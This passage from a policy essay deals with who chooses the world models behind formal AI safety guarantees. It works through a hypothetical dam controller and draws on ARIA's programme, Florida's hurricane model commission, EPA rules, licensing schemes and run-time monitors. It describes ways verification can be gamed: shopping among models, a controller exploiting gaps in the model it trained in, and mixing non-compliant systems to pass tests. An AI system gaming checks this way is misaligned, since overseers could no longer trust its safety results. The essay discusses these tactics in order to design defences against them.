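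A government-funded scheme followed, with timber dams, new woodland and a large storage area that was ready in 2015. That December, after heavy rain, the scheme's own analysts estimated that it had cut the peak flow by 15–20% and kept water out of some homes. The scheme differed from the group's design, partly because large embankments must meet reservoir safety law.

Pickering shows that residents can change what a model represents and that the result can be good enough for engineers to build on. But Pickering is only one town, there was no comparison group, and the estimated reduction in flow itself comes from modelling. The residents also wanted roughly the same thing as each other. At the dam, a model that protects the settlement may cost the power company money, so even a friendly working group would find it harder to agree.

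In 2003, David Cash and colleagues proposed three standards for judging scientific advice to decision-makers. *Credibility* means that the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate, *salience* that they are relevant to the decision, and *legitimacy* that the people who produced them were unbiased and treated opposing views and interests fairly. Raising one can lower another, as when a panel admits residents and may gain legitimacy but lose credibility with engineers. In Pickering, residents helped to choose what to model and hydrologists wrote the program, which is a sensible way to keep both legitimacy and credibility.

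Most groups won't have a year to build a model, so they will have to question an existing one. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Andrea Saltelli and 21 co-authors published a manifesto in *Nature* with five warnings for people who make or use models. The right-hand column rephrases each warning as a question a resident could ask.

| Warning | Question at the dam |
|---|---|
| Mind the assumptions | How much does the risk change if you vary all the uncertain settings at once? |
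| Mind the hubris | What did you add to make the model more detailed, and did it improve the predictions? |
| Mind the framing | Who chose the outcomes, and whose homes are on the map? |
| Mind the consequences | What will the operator do differently because of this number? |
| Mind the unknowns | What do you not know, and where have you written it down? |

No one needs to read code to ask these questions. The question about framing would have exposed the gap in the map of homes in a few minutes if someone from the settlement had been in the room.

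### How ARIA divides the work

In its calls for proposals from 2024 and 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme gives some of these decisions to the public and others to experts, roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes are acceptable, and at what risk? | Representative groups of stakeholders | Call for social research |
| How does the world respond to the AI's actions? | Experts in the field, with AI assistants | Call for software and interfaces |
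| Is the world model sound? | Human auditors, who compare it with leading scientific understanding | Call for machine learning |
| Which fields should come first? | ARIA, which prefers those with a solid scientific consensus | Call for applications |

The call for social research asks for ways to deliberate about "safety specifications, acceptable risk thresholds or success conditions", but doesn't list the choice among rival world models. It does invite other ideas, and suggests that social scientists could advise on the software in which people will write world models. One work it cites proposes that communities help build causal models of their own problems. ARIA now funds a team led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation to develop deliberative specifications, and another to work on better formal models of society.

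There is a good case for this division. Whether storms stall over the hills doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and a vote could remove model C just when the town most needs its warning. Excluding stakeholders from decisions about the world model also excludes the developer, a well-funded stakeholder. Ordinary people are much better at saying what they would tolerate than at checking equations. If early applications stay in fields where scientists agree, an expert audit may be enough to settle the facts.

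The order of the steps weakens this division. In Dalrymple's original thesis, people have to define a mathematical model of the surroundings before they can define safety in it, because a term such as "injured" is a statement about the model's variables. ARIA's call for theory likewise says that people can specify the right problems only with a rich vocabulary for what may happen in the world. If the experts give the model no variable for the settlement, its residents can't put their homes into the specification, however long they deliberate.

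The form of the specification also contains value judgements. Dalrymple gives an example in which an injury counts against the AI only if the person would have escaped it had the AI done nothing. This seemingly technical definition determines who can complain. At the dam, "nothing" could mean leaving the gates shut or leaving them to the human operators. Under the first reading, if shut gates would have led to an overflow that drowned the settlement anyway, a release that drowned it earlier might not count against the AI.

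The call for social research also covers how to draw *societal risk curves*, which show how often society will tolerate accidents that kill at least a given number of people. Suppose an overflow would kill eight people in the town and ninety in the settlement, which is missing from the registry's map. A regulator using that map would look up the tolerable frequency for eight deaths, when it should look up the frequency for 98, which would normally be much lower. A panel could draw the curve well and never learn that the model's death count was wrong.

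In a footnote about subjects such as crime, Dalrymple warns that a model's settings and structure "can encode bias in hard-to-notice ways", even if the model is fully transparent. In its call for applications, ARIA asks for data free of systemic bias or a plan to deal with the bias. But models can also be biased in subjects that sound like plain engineering. ARIA's examples of early applications include running water systems, and a flood map with missing homes is a biased model.

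Scientific consensus doesn't remove the difficulty. Engineers agree on the physics of power grids, another of ARIA's preferred fields. But even a grid model whose equations experts all approve might measure a power cut in megawatts lost, so that a cut to a factory looks worse than a cut to a street where people depend on medical equipment at home. The consensus test helps avoid disputes like the one between A and C, but a field can pass it and still have a dispute about what to count.

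Formal work on preferences tends to start after the value judgements inside a model have been made. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a rule that turns stakeholders' preferences into outcomes, and argues that most current systems ignore those preferences or give people no way to state them. Its basic model assumes that people care only about outcomes, and that the task imposes hard constraints that people may not fully know. In a safety guarantee, some of those constraints come from the world model, so someone has to be able to question them.

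Ammann's 2026 thesis partly addresses this. She wants tools that help stakeholders state their assumptions as well as their goals, including knowledge that is partial or hard to put into words. She also wants specifications to come close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection, and she lists how to contest verified systems as an open question. But she still places the public's preferences in the specification.

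Before experts build or choose a world model, the affected people should list the harms it must represent. This modest change would fix much of the problem. The experts would then decide how to represent those harms and would have to disclose publicly any they couldn't. After the first results, residents could ask for a missing outcome to be added but could not vote to change a probability. ARIA already wants stakeholders to keep adjusting the specification, so they would only need the same right over which outcomes the model includes.

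The experts would still decide which models are credible. ARIA's call for theory adopts the worst-case rule, so their decision can determine whether a system is judged safe. Residents shouldn't make that decision, but they should be able to see how the experts made it and to challenge them.

### Tests of a fair process

Norman Daniels and James Sabin faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they asked how health insurers could fairly refuse to pay for treatments. People disagreed about the principles, so Daniels and Sabin set conditions for the process: insurers must publish their reasons, the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people consider relevant, patients must be able to appeal, and someone must enforce all this. A process can meet such conditions and still produce a bad decision, but people who lose have better grounds to accept it. For the choice of a world model, a reviewer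 could apply these tests:

- Anyone can nominate a model, an expert or a harm that the model should represent, and the organisers publish the nominations they rejected. The invitation has to reach the settlement as well as registered addresses.
- Everyone who builds, weights or audits a model discloses who pays them and which models they have worked on. People with a conflict can give evidence but don't decide. ARIA already applies a rule like this to its own grants, where reviewers must withdraw from decisions about anyone with whom they have a real or apparent conflict.
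- The organisers give a written reason for every choice that could change the verdict, and say whether it rests on evidence or on a value judgement. A resident without training can follow it.
- The report records dissent along with its consequences. "One member disagreed" is not enough; readers need to know whether the controller would have passed if that member had been right. The report also names whoever wanted a harm left out of the model, as Dong and colleagues do for blocked plans.
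- Anyone whom the decision exposes to risk can appeal to people who took no part in it, on the grounds of new evidence, an undisclosed interest or a missing group. They can get help from an independent hydrologist without paying for it, and they don't need to own land to be heard.

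## Adopting a model officially and revising it

Even a fair process has to end with someone declaring which model counts. At the dam, the regulator would have to write the choice into the operator's licence, stop the developer from switching to a more lenient model, and decide what would reopen the question. Florida and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have long made such choices. Florida accepts several rival hurricane models and lets insurers choose among them. The EPA names preferred air-pollution models and makes anyone who wants to use a different one justify it.

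### Florida accepts several hurricane models

In 1995 Florida's legislature created an expert commission to judge the computer models that insurers use to predict hurricane losses. One aim was to "resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* requires insurers who submit home-insurance prices to the state to use methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable, without adjusting them.

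The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) describes how the commission reviews a model. A modelling company submits evidence that its model meets every standard in six groups, ranging from meteorology to software. The standards cover how well the model reproduces losses from past hurricanes and how its results respond to uncertain inputs. Specialists working for the commission then visit the company, inspect data and code, and watch the model run. They insist on live runs so that the company can't recalibrate the model to get the results it wants.

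The commission votes in public, and a model must meet every standard to pass. The company has 30 days to appeal, but the appeal goes back to the same commission.

A company explains its trade secrets in a closed session before the vote. Only the commission, its staff and specialists, and the company's people may attend, and the company collects everyone's notes at the end. The state records the session but keeps the recording secret. This lets the commission see much more than the company would show in public, but a homeowner who doubts the model can't check the parts that matter most.

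The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, and it reviews each model separately from its rivals, so acceptance doesn't mean that a model is right. Six models passed under the 2023 standards. Dusseau et al. (2026) cite a 2017 comparison by Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke Jr. of five hurricane models, in which the 95% confidence band for a once-in-100-years loss ran from $33 billion to $192 billion. They also note that little information about the testing of such models is public.

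The commission revises its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year. Its November 2025 report lists five of its twelve seats as vacant, including those for a meteorologist and a statistician. The commission needs seven members present to vote, so with only seven seats filled, a single absence would have prevented a vote. Whoever sets up a similar body for AI should plan how to keep its seats filled.

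The best-known dispute was about how often hurricanes will strike. In 2006 the modelling firm RMS, now part of Moody's, replaced the long-term average with a five-year forecast, which raised expected losses in Florida and neighbouring states by about 40%. The commission kept using the long-term record for price filings. In September 2007 it rejected nearly all the changes that private modelling companies had proposed to its standards, according to the law firm Colodny Fass, in *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007). It held a workshop on short-term models in January 2009. No hurricane made landfall in Florida between late 2005 and September 2016, which supports the commission's caution, though the quiet decade could also have been luck.

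### The EPA names a preferred model

A company that wants to build a large new source of air pollution in the United States usually has to use a model to show that the surrounding air will stay within legal limits. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to specify the models for such permits "with reasonable particularity", as the agency notes in *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System*. The agency lists these models in its guideline, which is Appendix W to one of its regulations. Permit applicants and states planning pollution cuts must use the listed models, according to EPA's *Air Quality Dispersion Modeling*. The main one, AERMOD, predicts how pollution spreads over distances of up to about 50 kilometres.

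A preferred model needs a published description, test data and a comparison with measured pollution. Its code can't be proprietary, so an opponent of a new power station can rerun the applicant's calculation. If no model clearly performs best, the EPA may choose on other grounds, such as past use and cost.

The guideline also has a section on alternative models (EPA, 2019). An applicant can use one by showing that its results are within 2% of the preferred model's, or that it matches measurements better for the job in question. If no preferred model suits the job, the applicant must meet conditions that include scientific peer review, evidence that the model isn't biased towards underestimates, and a protocol agreed in advance. A regional EPA office decides, and the agency's Model Clearinghouse checks that offices treat similar cases alike.

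At the dam, the regulator might name model C as the default and require a developer who prefers model A to show that A predicts extreme inflows better. The developer probably couldn't, because the records contain so few extreme inflows. If the regulator named A instead, the residents would face the same burden and probably couldn't meet it either. The choice of default therefore matters most where data are scarce, and for a safety limit the default should be a cautious model.

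Using one official model hides disagreement without removing it. The guideline describes errors of 10 to 40% in the highest predicted concentrations as typical, so a project predicted to come in 5% under the limit may exceed it. Courts can also reject the use of an official model. In *Ohio v. EPA* (1986), a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had acted arbitrarily by using a model called CRSTER to set sulphur dioxide limits for two power plants near Cleveland without adequately testing it at those sites.

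Revision is slow because each change to the guideline goes through public comment and can be challenged in court. The EPA proposed AERMOD in April 2000 but did not adopt it until November 2005, in *Revision to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2005). Major revisions followed in 2017 and 2024. The 2017 revision withdrew preferred status from CALPUFF, a model of long-distance pollution that the agency had adopted in 2003.

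An AI regulator could combine the two systems, using the EPA's open code and burden of proof with Florida's supervised runs and regular revision. A developer may have good reasons to keep its controller secret, but those reasons are much weaker for the world model, because it describes other people's surroundings.

### Choosing the model that gives the right answer

When several models are official, a company can choose the one that gives the result it prefers. Cole, Macpherson and McCullough (2010) found that hurricane models use much the same factors but treat them differently, so the choice of model could have a dramatic effect on prices. At the time, Florida insurers could use only one model to set prices. Experts told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that insurers often ran several models and chose the result that best suited their purpose, such as convincing regulators that prices had to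 rise.

A dam developer would look for a low flood estimate instead. Suppose the controller is unsafe, but each plausible flood model has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. If the errors are independent, a developer who tries ten models has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one that passes it.

The model should be named before the proof is run, but a developer who chooses it can test models in private first. The regulator should therefore choose the model, and the developer should hand over a fixed copy of the controller before the official run.

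A controller can also exploit gaps in a model that its developer knows well. If the controller trained in model A, where storms never stall, it may have learned that a full reservoir is always safe. An independent tester should therefore run the same copy of the controller in rival models, including some the developer didn't use in training. The regulator should publish every result, including failures, and say how many models the developer tried.

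Averaging the official models also leaves less room for choice. Florida law now lets insurers use a straight average for flood insurance, and the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, reports 2026 losses from an average of the Verisk and Moody's models. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) has to arrange enough funding for a once-in-50-years storm season. In October 2025 a TWIA committee recommended combining four models, weighting the highest and lowest results at 20% each and the middle two at 30% each, according to Insurance Journal's *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season* (2025). TWIA also publishes the four models' results separately in its *2026 Rate Adequacy Analysis*.

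The Texas rule makes it hard to favour a model for its answer, because the weights depend only on rank. But it gives less weight to the most alarming model whether or not the evidence supports that model. At the dam, a fifth of the weight would still be enough for C to fail the controller.

### Licences that only safe developers would buy

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider how a regulator could get developers of unsafe systems to choose to stay out of the market. A developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which sets how much the developer may earn depending on the evidence about its system. The regulator offers only licences on which a non-compliant developer can't expect to recover the fee, but every compliant developer must be able to find one it expects to profit from.

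Suppose the fee at the dam is £1 million, and the licence pays out only if the dam doesn't overflow during a set period. The payout should be just large enough for an operator whose yearly risk is exactly 0.001 to break even.

| Period | Payment if there is no overflow | Expected profit if the risk is 0.0002 | Expected profit if the risk is 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £1.001 million | £800 | −£4,000 |
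| 50 years | £1.051 million | £41,000 | −£182,000 |

The incentives over one year are tiny because almost any operator gets through a year without an overflow. The scheme works much better when evidence arrives quickly. Singh and colleagues tested it on two programs that tell land birds from waterbirds in photographs. One often relied on the background, such as water, and the other was trained in a way that made this less likely. As test photographs accumulated, the second program's licence grew to its cap of 250, against a fee of 15, while the first program's licence never recovered the fee.

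A more serious limitation is that the scheme relies on developers knowing whether they comply. An operator who sincerely trusts model A expects to make £800 and buys the licence, even if model C is right. The fee deters developers who know their system is unsafe but not those who believe in the wrong model, who are the bigger worry at the dam.

Singh and colleagues also prove that such a scheme can separate compliant from non-compliant developers perfectly only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. The set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. In one experiment, they banned three patterns of results. A regulator that tested only for each pattern separately licensed a developer who mixed all three at random.

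The worst-case rule requires a system to pass every test on a list, and such requirements usually break this condition. Suppose controller X has a yearly risk of 0.0016 under model B and 0.0002 under model C, while controller Y has the reverse. Both fail the rule, but an operator who tosses a coin each year to choose between them passes, with a risk of 0.0009 under either model. If the evidence consisted of simulated years in both models, no set of licences could exclude X and Y but admit the coin-tosser.

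The coin toss keeps the risk below the limit whichever of the two models is right, so it isn't obviously cheating. The regulator could refuse all such mixtures, but that would exclude some systems that comply. It could limit a weighted average instead, but that would bring back the argument about weights. At the dam, the regulator needs neither rule because it can run the verifier itself. Singh and colleagues designed their scheme for regulators who can observe only a system's behaviour.

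### Monitoring the model after approval

Once the controller is running, someone has to keep comparing the world model with events. Waiting for an accident to test the model is far too slow. The chance of 100 years without an overflow is 92% under model B (0.9992¹⁰⁰) and 61% under model C (0.995¹⁰⁰), so a century of safe operation would reduce the odds of C against B by only about a third.

A *run-time monitor*, a program that checks incoming observations against the model, should test predictions whose outcomes will be known much sooner. Suppose the chance each year of an inflow above 600 cubic metres a second is 5% under B and 12.5% under C. A year with such an inflow multiplies the odds of C against B by 0.125/0.05, or 2.5, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.875/0.95, or about 0.92.

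The monitor can start a score at 1 and multiply it by the right number each year. If the score reaches 20, the record strongly favours C. Four extreme years in the first twelve would be enough. If B is right, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This follows from the same fact about Bayesian updating that Bengio and colleagues use for their guardrail. The regulator can therefore check every year without raising the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%.

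The score can also fall far enough to count against C, dropping below one twentieth after 37 years without an extreme inflow. A score based only on overflows would take about 710 years to fall that far. But a good record on inflows is indirect evidence, because C could be wrong about ordinary extreme inflows and still be right that a stalled storm would overflow the dam.

A single observation can refute a model, such as a reliable inflow reading of 950 cubic metres a second when the proof assumes that inflow never exceeds 900. The monitor should look for observations like this as well as comparing models B and C, because both may be wrong.

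An alarm is useful only if something safer can take over. Engineers often pair an advanced controller with a simple *fallback controller* that they understand better. In one version of this design, the verifier only has to prove that the system will stay in a state from which the fallback can recover over the next few steps, rather than that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely.

Suppose the fallback at the dam needs 36 hours to lower a full reservoir safely, but a stalled storm can fill the remaining space in 24. Switching to the fallback when the storm arrives would be too late, so the advanced controller must always leave enough space for the fallback to work. Calculating that space again requires a flood model. A fallback therefore still requires choosing a model, but it may make the choice easier, because a two-day forecast is easier to check than a thousand-year one.

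### Expiry dates and agreed triggers

Florida's acceptance of a model under the 2025 standards expires on 1 November 2029, though insurers may keep using the model for another 120 days. The commission suspends acceptance immediately if it finds that expected losses for any ZIP code differ by more than 1% between the version in use and the accepted version. If the company doesn't fix the problem within 60 days, the model loses acceptance, subject to appeal.

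Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest that an AI system could run for a limited time and then stop or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. An expiry date makes the developer justify running the system longer, so critics don't have to force a review. Any change to the controller should also end the guarantee, because the proof covers only the version the verifier checked. Repeating the proof takes little work, so this needn't slow useful updates much.

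A review is easier if the parties have already agreed what would change their minds. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a method for this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) and illustrated it with water management in the Rhine delta. Planners list possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goals. They then map the routes from one action to the next, and choose which signals to monitor and what values would trigger a switch. People who disagree about the future can still agree on the first action and the triggers.

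The dam's operator could start at the lower water level, where the overflow risk is within the limit under all three models. Suppose it first builds a wall that cuts the yearly chance of a release flooding the settlement to 0.0001. The parties might then agree on the following triggers.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The score falls below one twentieth | The regulator reconsiders whether C is credible, and the company may apply to fill the reservoir |
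| The score rises above 20 | The company starts building a second spillway, which takes eight years |
| An inflow exceeds 900 cubic metres a second | The fallback takes over and the guarantee lapses |

The company has a reason to accept this plan because good evidence could restore its lost revenue, and the residents have one because bad evidence leads to construction without another long argument. But a trigger has to come early enough for the response to finish in time. If storms became more frequent within three years, an eight-year spillway project would be too slow, and the operator would have to lower the water further in the meantime.

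Parties can also try to renegotiate a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. The licence should therefore make the response automatic and require anyone who wants to cancel it to apply in public. An automatic response is even more important for an AI system that its developer updates every few months, since a two-year review might finish after the system has gone out of use.

### The record that should accompany a guarantee

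Anyone who relies on a guarantee should be able to see on one page which choices it depends on. This example is for the dam at the lower water level, with the wall in place. Each risk is the yearly chance that at least one home floods, including homes the land registry doesn't list.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and limit | Gate controller, version 3; a risk of no more than 0.001 |
| Models considered | A, B and C. The regulator named them on 3 March and ran the first official proof on 20 March. A and B share code |
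| Models excluded, with reasons | D, because it averages inflow over a month and misses short peaks. Its estimate of the overflow risk was close to zero |
| Known gaps | Nobody has modelled a stalled storm over dry ground |
| Rule and weights | Worst-case rule, so no weights. Equal weights would give 0.0004 |
| Result under each model | A: 0.00013. B: 0.00023. C: 0.00093. The controller passes under all three |
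| Other runs | At the full water level, C puts the overflow risk alone at 0.005, and the controller fails |
| Dissent, with consequences | The company's hydrologist thinks melting snow caused the 1911 flood. If so, C's overflow risk at the full level is 0.0025, which still fails. A resident doubts that the wall will hold. If it doesn't, the risk under C is about 0.021 and the controller fails at the lower level too |
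| Triggers for review | The three agreed signals, or any change to the controller or the flood models |
| Expiry | Four years from approval, after which the fallback takes over unless the controller passes again |
| Responsibility | The name of the person who defends the choice of models, and the address for appeals |
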